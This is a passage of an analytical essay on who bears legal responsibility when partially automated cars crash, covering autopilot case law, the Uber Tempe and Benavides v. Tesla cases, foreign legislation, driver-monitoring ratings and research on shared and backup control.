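*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) found that American courts and regulators mostly kept holding pilots and airlines responsible for crashes, rather than the makers of autopilots, as machines took over more of the flying. Newspapers had been calling autopilots foolproof since 1916. In 1947, an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic on autopilot while most of its crew played cards and read, and by the 1950s autopilots were standard in airliners.

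A pilot could be at fault for using the autopilot wrongly or for not using it at all. In a 1975 case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the small plane's pilot for leaving the autopilot off. In an earlier case, an airliner hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual had warned of the danger.

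American certification guidance for small aircraft allows a pilot three seconds in normal flight, and one second during an approach, to begin correcting an autopilot malfunction after recognising it. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

Courts treated cruise control in much the same way. In 1969, a New Jersey motorist named Packin blamed his cruise control when the police caught him speeding, but the court upheld his conviction. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* reports that the judge declared the driver in full control, and argues that this no longer holds when software does much of the driving.

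The manufacturers succeeded partly because fault was hard to prove. One aircraft maker did lose, after a jury saw evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged. But crashes usually destroy such evidence, and lawyers told Elish and Hwang that electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones. The record therefore can't show how often the autopilots were to blame.

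### The default at Level 2

After a crash, prosecutors can charge the driver with an offence, and victims can sue her for carelessness. Level 2 automation changes little about either, because she must still watch the road. She can't defend herself by pointing out that the car was steering.

Victims can also sue the manufacturer, but they have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause the crash. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and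 that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) describes a crash that shows how an ordinary consumer's expectations can differ from the instructions. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a car on a European motorway when that car swerved round a stationary van. The Tesla hit the van. Its driver, who had done nothing, explained that the car "did not brake as it normally does". Tesla responded to such crashes by saying that it had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The driver's explanation is a poor defence against a charge of careless driving, but it could help a victim suing the manufacturer.

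The two most serious tests of this default have been American cases, one that led to the prosecution of a paid operator and one that led to a verdict against a carmaker.

### Tempe: the operator pleads guilty

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car because Uber had stopped using a second operator some months earlier. Her job was the same as a Level 2 driver's, although the car was not a Level 2 model.

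The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

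Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and didn't brake until after it. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. At its earlier speed of 43 mph, the car would travel 108 metres in that time, and hard braking would stop it in about 23 metres. If Vasquez could have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors did, she could have waited more than four seconds to brake and still stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

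The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to guard against complacency. Uber banned operators from using a phone while driving, but managers seldom checked the recordings from inside the cars.

Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the programme, not watching it. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber suspended testing after the crash, resumed it with two operators in each car, and sold the self-driving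 business in 2020.

Prosecutors could point to a person who had broken a clear rule, while Uber's failures were spread across many decisions. This explains the difference in outcome better than it justifies it. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much the effects of supervising a car that usually drives well should reduce her blame.

In experiments Avery reports in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, people eligible for jury service put most of the fault on a human who took over from a machine, even when that person probably couldn't have met any reasonable standard of care. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between them. Teaching participants about handovers seemed to correct part of the bias, so Avery suggests that judges could explain the problem to juries. Avery also expected technology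 companies to have the advantage in the first cases to reach court.

### Benavides v. Tesla: one-third of the fault

A Miami jury put most of the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo on the driver, George McGee, but still ordered Tesla to pay heavy damages. McGee had Autopilot on and was reaching for his dropped phone. According to Marquette University Law School, an earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. But the victims of McGee's crash, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot or on him.

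*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out agreed facts that gave Tesla a strong argument. McGee accepted that driving safely was his job and that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He had overridden the cruise control's 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, a message on the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

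Other facts helped the plaintiffs. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He had already received one on the day of the crash. He often got round the strikeouts by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on motorways and similar roads, yet the company let it run on the two-lane road where he crashed. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no warning of them and didn't brake.

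The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the company should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause, that its warnings were clear, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The business groups supporting the company added that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane would also brake for dangers that weren't there.

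Tesla's expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to see whether their emergency systems could prevent a similar crash. The judge excluded the daytime tests at 25 mph as too unlike the real crash, but found the night-time tests similar enough. The tests are relevant to whether Tesla's emergency braking was unusually poor, but they don't address the complaint that Autopilot should not have been available to this driver on this road.

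Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. But she thought changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have locked him out of the system that day. The strikeouts make that plausible, and they show that Tesla had recorded his inattention without effectively stopping it.

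In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled a separate lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The total, $42.6 million, is 33% of the full compensation of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Unless it wins on appeal, Tesla therefore has to pay about $243 million, nearly twice the full compensation.

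Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. An appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and its allies argue that the verdict punishes a company for adding safety technology and will discourage others from doing so. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court does neither, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the total to about $170 million without changing the finding of fault.

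Tesla also argues that Florida law allows no punitive damages here, because they require a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. It relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Even if that argument succeeds, Tesla could still owe the $42.6 million in compensatory damages.

Few other courts have had a chance to answer these questions. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Tesla misled buyers through the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements. A confidential settlement may compensate a family, but it doesn't show other drivers or carmakers how a jury would have divided the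 fault. In Florida's legislature, a bill to limit manufacturers' liability stalled in committee in March, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

### Germany, Britain and China

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let people look away while a Level 3 system drives. The person who switched the system on is still legally the driver. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals a takeover, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended.

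Even when a car is driving itself, German law requires its keeper, usually the owner, to compensate victims whether or not anyone was careless. Compulsory insurance covers the cost. If automated driving caused the crash, the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries under this strict liability doubles from €5 million to €10 million. The driver is liable too unless she can show that she wasn't at fault. It could help her case if she was permitted to look away while the system was driving. The manufacturer pays only if someone proves that the car was defective.

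Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she can operate the controls but isn't driving. While an authorised system drives, prosecutors can't charge her with offences that arise from how the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things such as insurance. If the car issues a takeover request, her immunity lasts until she takes control or a set transition period ends. After that, she has a driver's responsibilities again.

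The company that obtained the authorisation, normally the manufacturer, answers to a regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the immunity doesn't yet protect ordinary motorists.

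Chinese legislators gave a draft revision of the road traffic law its first reading on 25 August 2026, according to *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026). Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while an automated driving system is active. The driver would remain responsible in a car with only Level 2 functions, or in an automated car with the system off. A Level 3 driver would also have to take over within a set time after a takeover request.

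Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes the change as covering both crashes and violations, but the clause that 武 reports covers violations, which carry penalties. A manufacturer held responsible for a red-light violation won't necessarily owe all the compensation for a resulting crash.

China has approved a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is able to take over, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, according to AutoLab's *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？* (2026). Manufacturers will also have to keep a safety file current through every software update. The standard doesn't specify who pays after a crash, but a manufacturer would find it much harder to defend a car that failed to detect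 that its driver was asleep.

All three countries still rely on a human at Level 3. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) examined five legal responses to automation and found that simply adding a human to a system, or removing one, tended to undermine what lawmakers wanted to protect. A legal duty to take over could have the same effect if lawmakers treat it as evidence that drivers are able to take over.

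### Eight seconds without a response

Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request while the driver is reading, and the driver doesn't respond. The system stays on, and eight seconds after the request the car hits a stationary van and injures someone in the van.

| Rules | The driver | The manufacturer | Who pays the victim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, in force | Probably failed to take over without delay; presumed at fault | Liable if the car was defective | The car's insurer |
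| Britain, not yet fully in force | Immune from driving charges only if the transition period is still running | Answers to the regulator for how the car drove | The car's insurer |
| China, draft | No penalty for a violation while the system was active; compensation less clear | Answers for the violation | Insurers, under existing law |

In Germany, the driver's best defence would be that she couldn't have noticed the request to take over or that eight seconds wasn't enough. She would have a much better case if the car had crashed two seconds after the request, because the average takeover takes longer than that.

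In Britain, whether the driver is immune depends on the length of the transition period. She would still be immune at second 8 if the period were ten seconds, but would have lost her immunity at second 6 if it were six. Under the Act, an authorised car should also cope safely when nobody responds, so the regulator could ask why it hit the van.

Under the Chinese draft, the manufacturer would be responsible for any violation at second 8 because the system was still active. The victim or an insurer might argue that the driver should share the cost because they ignored the request.

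A Level 2 driver would have a much weaker defence. She should have been watching the road before second 0, so she would normally be responsible whether or not the car warned her. The manufacturer would be liable only if the victim could prove a defect, as in Benavides.

### Who was driving at the moment of impact?

If the system switches itself off at second 7.5, the driver has half a second left before impact, which is too little to do anything useful. But if the law considers only whether the system was active at impact, she counts as the one driving. 武 reports that the Chinese industry sees such last-moment exits as a problem for regulators to resolve. They can happen without the manufacturer planning them, because a system may shut down when it encounters a situation it can't handle.

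McGee's Autopilot shut down about 1.65 seconds before his crash, with a visual alert and no recorded reason. He was travelling at 62 mph and was 46 metres from the Chevrolet he hit. Even if he had braked hard at that instant, he would have needed 48 metres to stop. With a one-second reaction time, he would still have hit the car at about 49 mph. The shutdown therefore came too late for him to stop, although he would have had a much better chance if he had been watching the road.

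A fairer rule would consider who was driving when there was still time to prevent the crash. The German duty to take over comes close, because it depends on a request or on circumstances the driver should have noticed. The British immunity is meant to last through the transition period, so the driver shouldn't lose it if the system disengages early. Either approach needs an accurate record of the seconds before impact.

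German law requires a Level 3 car to record the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover or a technical fault occurs. Those records would show when the request came and whether the system was still on at second 8. To decide whether the driver could have prevented the crash, a court would also need to know how she used the pedals and steering wheel, what warnings she received, what the sensors detected and, ideally, where she was looking.

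The manufacturer often controls those records. Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that it didn't have key data from McGee's car. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla points out that the judge rejected a claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But a family without an expert might never have obtained the data.

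Records can also undermine a driver's account. The driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026 blamed Autopilot, and the family of the woman killed sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that he pressed the accelerator all the way down and "overrode" the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That finding greatly helps Tesla, but it may not end the case, since McGee had also been pressing the accelerator.

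European victims should soon find it easier to get such evidence. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence. If a manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The rules apply only to products that go on the market after that date, so they won't help people hit by cars already on the road.

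## Can design keep the driver able to recover?

Good records help a court decide who could have prevented a crash, but they come too late to help the people in it. Carmakers and regulators can also try to make the driver more likely to recover control. Most of their methods keep the driver's job the same and push her to do it. Others reduce what she has to do, and one proposal would have the car do the job instead.

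### Watching the driver

The older way to monitor a driver uses a sensor in the steering column that measures torque, the small turning force of a hand on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car warns her. The sensor can't detect where she is looking, and it can miss a hand that is holding the wheel still. A camera aimed at her face tracks her head and eyes, but a phone held in front of the windscreen can fool it, as happened with Ford's system in Philadelphia.

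When the car detects inattention, it usually starts with a light or a message, then adds sounds, vibrations or a pulse of the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Some cars eventually slow to a stop and lock her out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two trials, each a month long, of how people behave under such systems. In one, 14 people who had never used this kind of automation drove a Tesla that checked their attention only through the steering wheel. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, or one every three miles. About half of these came while the driver had a hand on the wheel. Drivers let the warnings escalate 72 times, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so losing the system for a trip evidently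 did little to deter misuse.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. In the seconds around each reminder, drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than they had at the start. They had learned to nudge the wheel to clear a reminder before it escalated. The trial had no group without reminders, so it can't show whether drivers would have paid even less attention without them.

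In the other trial, 29 people drove a Volvo that required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. Even with improved reminders, the last group was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study in which drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month with Volvo's system.

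Drivers therefore respond to reminders, but there is much less evidence that reminders keep them attentive over time. Even attention may not be enough. On Volvo's test track, reminders kept drivers looking at the road, but more than a quarter still hit the object.

### What the safety ratings reward

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Under the criteria in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), an inattentive driver should get two kinds of warning together, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds the car should add a third kind or begin to slow down, and by 35 seconds it must be slowing. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers almost 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds.

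Of the first 14 systems rated, 11 were poor, two were marginal and one, from Lexus, was acceptable. Only General Motors' system met all the requirements for handling an unresponsive driver, which include calling for help and keeping the automation off for the rest of the drive.

IIHS published its first safeguard ratings nine days after the Philadelphia crash. Its *partial automation safeguards* rates BlueCruise on the Mustang Mach-E, the model in both fatal Ford crashes, poor overall, but rates its attention reminders good and its driver monitoring acceptable. The good rating for reminders is compatible with the San Antonio crash, because the driver in IIHS's test looks away continuously, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing back.

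Europe's programme sets stricter time limits. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car earns points for warning a driver who looks away for three to four seconds at a stretch. If her eyes don't return to the road within three seconds of the warning, the car may treat her as unresponsive. It must then begin an emergency stop within five seconds of a further, distinct warning. The car could therefore be slowing down about 12 seconds after she looked away.

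Euro NCAP also rewards cars that compensate for a distracted driver. Their collision warning or emergency braking has to trigger at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At the San Antonio speed, a car travels about 7 metres in that time. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on the driver changing her habits.

The phone test includes phones held on the upper left and right of the wheel, and phones held in view of the windscreen, but it excludes the central part of the driver's view. A car could therefore earn every phone point and still fail to detect a phone held directly between the driver's eyes and the road.

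Drivers who find warnings annoying may turn them off. Euro NCAP therefore lets a car that also intervenes suppress its distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged one. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) also allows the programme to withhold points from a feature that drivers seriously object to. Both rules make drivers more likely to leave monitoring on, but under the first, a persistently distracted driver may hear only one warning per trip.

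Euro NCAP grades driving assistance separately from its star rating, and this grading addresses Bainbridge's problem directly. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) caps a car's score for how well it assists at its score for keeping the driver engaged. A system with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60 for assistance, so improving its automation earns nothing unless the maker also does more to involve the driver.

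But half of the engagement score comes from information, such as the dashboard display, the handbook and the system's name. A name containing "assist" earns ten points, while "auto" or "pilot" earns none. Honest names are worth having, but many of Volvo's drivers waited for the car to act even though they knew its limits. The other half of the score is for monitoring the driver and letting her steer along with the car, which is closer to what she needs in an emergency.

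### What the NTSB wants changed

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations from the Ford investigations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford in April. It wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2. The monitoring would have to add up short glances away from the road, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight, and repeat its warnings often enough to minimize the time the driver looks away. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars without waiting for a rule.

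Other recommendations would restrict the automation. Under them, Ford would let BlueCruise run only with emergency braking on and stop it from speeding excessively, and the Department of Transportation would issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, so a cap below those speeds would at least keep it in the range where it might respond to them. But drivers might not want a system that is slower than the surrounding traffic.

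The NTSB can't impose any of this. After earlier crashes, it pressed six carmakers to stop relying on steering-wheel torque alone, and it still rates one company's response as unacceptable. It also asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop joint driver-monitoring standards, but NHTSA told NTSB investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown no interest. NHTSA has continued its research without issuing a standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the automation is on.

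### Better handovers

A good takeover request gets the driver's attention, tells her what is wrong and leaves her time to act. Drivers respond faster to sound than to a visual signal alone, and designers can start with a mild warning and make it more urgent. These warnings help only if the car detects the problem early enough.

A car could also show the driver an estimate of how well it can drive itself, before she has to take over. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested such a display in a 2013 simulator study of automated driving in snow. Drivers who could see the estimate rise and fall took over faster when they had to, but spent less time looking at the road. That is a worthwhile trade-off at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away. At Level 2, the display could encourage them to watch it instead of the traffic, and it would not help if the estimate was too high.

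Training seems to help more through practice than through explanation. Volvo's drivers did no better after videos and explicit warnings than after a short manual, but in many experiments people took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

Research on memory suggests that drivers may need more practice at step-by-step procedures than at continuous control such as steering. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews old experiments on how well people retain skills. In one from 1958, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead. When they came back after one to two years, they were worse for about the first 15 minutes. Other research found that people generally retain this kind of continuous control well and forget procedures more readily.

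If the same is true of driving, a motorist who has not taken over for a year can probably still steer, but may be slow to check the road, take the wheel and make sure the automation is off. Carmakers could have her rehearse these steps on a quiet road every few weeks. Airline pilots already return to simulators regularly, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have them fly by hand more often. However, rehearsals that begin with an alert from the car would teach the driver to respond to alerts, and might strengthen her belief that the car will always alert her when she needs to take over.

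### When nobody answers

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It first allowed them only up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available, not just in her seat, by looking for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it can't find enough of them, it must warn her, and then issue a takeover request if she still shows no sign of being available. China's coming standard for Level 3 requires a similar check.

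After issuing a takeover request, the car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. The table shows how far it travels if it holds its speed during the wait and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the maximum normally intended under the regulation for a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

| Stage | Distance from 60 km/h | Distance from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request begins | 0 m | 0 m |
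| Warning must have escalated, with a signal she can feel (4 s) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest normal start of the minimal-risk manoeuvre (10 s) | 167 m | 361 m |
| Car has stopped | 201 m | 524 m |

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching it, which it can do using a map. It can't detect a load falling off a lorry half a kilometre in advance, so the regulation also requires it to brake hard by itself when a collision is imminent. After a severe fault, it may begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

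This is better than relying on the driver. The slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than 25 seconds to respond, by which time a car following these rules would have stopped. But the manoeuvre begins only if the car detects that it needs help, so it doesn't protect against a silent failure. It may also leave the car stationary in a motorway lane at night, like the cars the two Fords hit. Moving to the hard shoulder is safer if there is one and the car can change lanes to reach it.

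Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers supervised systems. Because the driver is supposed to be watching, it concentrates on keeping her engaged and doesn't guarantee her ten seconds to take over. After she looks away for about five seconds, the car must tell her to look back at the road, escalate the warnings if she doesn't, and finally bring itself to a stop. The first version required hands on the wheel. Amendments that took effect in 2025 allow hands-free driving on motorways and some manoeuvres that the car starts by itself.

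In effect, Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for driving during the ten seconds after it signals the driver to take over, while Regulation 171 treats the driver as available throughout and requires the car to act only when she visibly isn't. If a supervised car fails to detect a stopped vehicle while she is looking straight ahead, that sequence of warnings won't start. Neither regulation binds the United States, which doesn't use the UN system for approving cars.

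### Sharing the wheel

With all of these remedies, either the car or the driver is driving at any moment, and one sometimes has to hand over to the other. Engineers call this traded control. In shared control, both act at the same time. The most common form in cars is haptic, meaning it works through touch. A motor gently turns the steering wheel in the direction the computer would steer, and the driver can go along with it or push against it. The wheel stays connected to the tyres throughout.

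David Abbink argues for this approach in his debate with Joost de Winter. He thinks that as long as drivers are responsible for recovering from failures, they should share control, because they can then feel what the automation is doing and are already steering when it goes wrong. In a simulator experiment he cites, a sensor failed just before a bend and the car gave no warning. Every driver using ordinary automation left the road, while those sharing control stayed on it. The Delft experiment with the motorcyclist also supports sharing control, since its drivers reacted faster when they and the car turned the wheel together.

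De Winter replies that shared control gives up most of the benefit of automation. In one study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. But they also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could easily cancel out such a small gain. And if the driver wants to change lanes while the computer is steering to stay in the lane, she has to steer against it, and may switch the system off.

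He also cites an experiment on emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest. From the experiment's results, de Winter calculates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared, with weak guidance | 228 |

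The calculation is a good argument for letting the car act alone in a sudden emergency. It is a weaker argument about supervised driving, because it starts at the emergency and leaves out how the preceding half hour affected the driver. As Abbink points out, nobody keeps a foot on the accelerator and relies on emergency braking to stop the car, so drivers have little chance to become complacent about it.

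Bastiaan Petermeijer, who adjudicates the debate, finds little evidence for Abbink's central claim. Shared control keeps a driver's hands busy, but her mind might still wander after months of use. De Winter and colleagues end by agreeing that traded control suits simple roads where the car can give long notice or stop safely by itself, and that shared control suits moderately complex roads where the car's limits are hard to predict. By that reasoning, Level 2 systems on city streets should use shared control instead of traded control.

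Carmakers can adopt part of the idea without redesigning the car. IIHS marks down lane-centring systems that switch off when the driver steers, as Tesla's and General Motors' did, because in its view this discourages drivers from taking part in the driving.

### Reversing the roles

Researchers at Delft have proposed that the human should drive while the automation acts as the backup. The computer then does the monitoring, and its attention doesn't lapse from boredom as a person's can. *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) compares this arrangement with supervised and manual driving.

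The researchers put 91 students in a desktop simulator and analysed the results of 89. Each drive lasted under three minutes, and everyone also had to remember numbers and enter them on a laptop to the side. A fallen tree appeared after about a minute, leaving roughly five seconds to respond at 70 km/h. A stalled motorcycle appeared a minute later, leaving about two seconds. The researchers programmed the automation to drive through both.

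Some participants supervised the car, with or without a hand on the wheel. Others drove it themselves while an eye tracker tracked their gaze. The automated backup had two versions. One took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, steering to the centre of the lane and gradually slowing the car. The other took over only if the driver was looking away and it also predicted a collision or a departure from the road. Half of the drivers with a backup could see when it was active, and the rest believed they were driving an ordinary car.

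Of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel, 10 did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on it. By the time of the motorcycle they had learned to expect trouble, and only two in each group did nothing. The benefit of holding the wheel conflicts with Volvo's results, perhaps because some of these students weren't sure they were allowed to intervene and took having a hand on the wheel as a sign that they were.

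The supervisors were visually distracted for 75% of the drive on average, compared with 54% for people with a backup and 53% for those driving manually. Cabrall and colleagues report that supervisors failed to respond in 31% of encounters with an obstacle, while people with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid it in only 3%. These two failure rates are not directly comparable, because the 31% comes from records of steering and braking and the 3% from an experimenter's notes on drivers who hit something.

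The collisions give a much less flattering picture of the backup:

| Arrangement | Encounters with an obstacle | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 24 | 0 |
| Backup acts when the driver looks away | 52 | 12 |
| Backup acts when she looks away and it predicts danger | 50 | 33 |

In 19 of these 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the car. The car was supposed to return control after the driver had looked at the road for two seconds, but a programming mistake had doubled this to four. A driver who looked up as the motorcycle appeared had only two seconds. Another 18 collisions came from other faults in how the system switched control between driver and car.

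The automatic backup in this study was programmed not to avoid the obstacles, whereas any real one would brake, so it would be unfair to conclude that such backups cause crashes. The study offers reasonable evidence that people who are driving stay more involved than people who are supervising, at least for three minutes, but no evidence that the backup would rescue them. It also shows that reversing the roles doesn't eliminate the handover. If a driver looks up in time but the computer still classifies her as distracted, it can lock her out.

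Drivers clearly preferred the version that waited for danger, which controlled the car 17% of the time instead of 56%. Among those who could see when the backup was active, satisfaction averaged 6.3 out of 10 instead of 3.9. The researchers also favour keeping the backup invisible, reasoning that people can't rely on something they don't know about, but they found no significant difference in distraction between the visible and invisible versions. An owner would also discover the backup the first time it saved her, and could start relying on it then.

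With ordinary emergency braking, and in the cars that Japan's restricted licence allows older people to drive, the person already does the driving and the car acts as the backup. The backup in the Delft proposal would also steer and take account of where the driver is looking. But the driver would still have to drive the whole way, so the proposal offers nothing to someone who bought automation to do less of the driving.

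### Ability, or a record of inattention?

A warning may bring an inattentive driver's eyes back to the road in time, and it also creates a log entry. George McGee's 23 strikeouts did little to keep him attentive, but they were useful to the lawyers on both sides. If drivers learn to dismiss a monitoring system's warnings, the system mostly produces evidence for later trials. The crash notifications and data recorders that the NTSB wants also mostly produce such evidence, but investigators need them to find out which designs fail.

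A remedy restores the driver's ability to recover only if it gives her more time, a better grasp of the situation or less to do. Lower speeds and earlier takeover requests give her more time. Shared control may improve her grasp of what is happening, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre lets the car avoid a crash if she doesn't respond. Gaze monitoring can also help if it detects early that she has looked away, but it can't restore her understanding once she has lost it.

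On the motorway trip, the driver had about one second to brake for the stopped car. If she was looking ahead when the van moved aside, even the best gaze camera on the market would not have warned her. Neither UN regulation would have required the car to alert her, because it hadn't detected that she needed to take over. If she had been driving herself with an automatic backup, her foot would already have been near the brake and she would have chosen her own distance from the van, but she might still have needed the car to brake for her.

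## Should carmakers skip the stage that relies on a human backup?

A car that can always get to safety on its own doesn't need a backup driver. Google decided to aim for one after lending an early supervised system to its employees. Most carmakers instead sell more supervised cars every year, while Level 3 systems have nearly vanished from European showrooms.

### What Google saw on its cameras

By autumn 2012, Google's software was good enough for people outside the project to try. Waymo, as Google's self-driving car project is now called, gives its own account of the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers, all Google employees, commuted in a Lexus. They drove it to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched on the automation. Google told them to pay attention 100% of the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms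 promising to do so, and they knew a camera was filming them.

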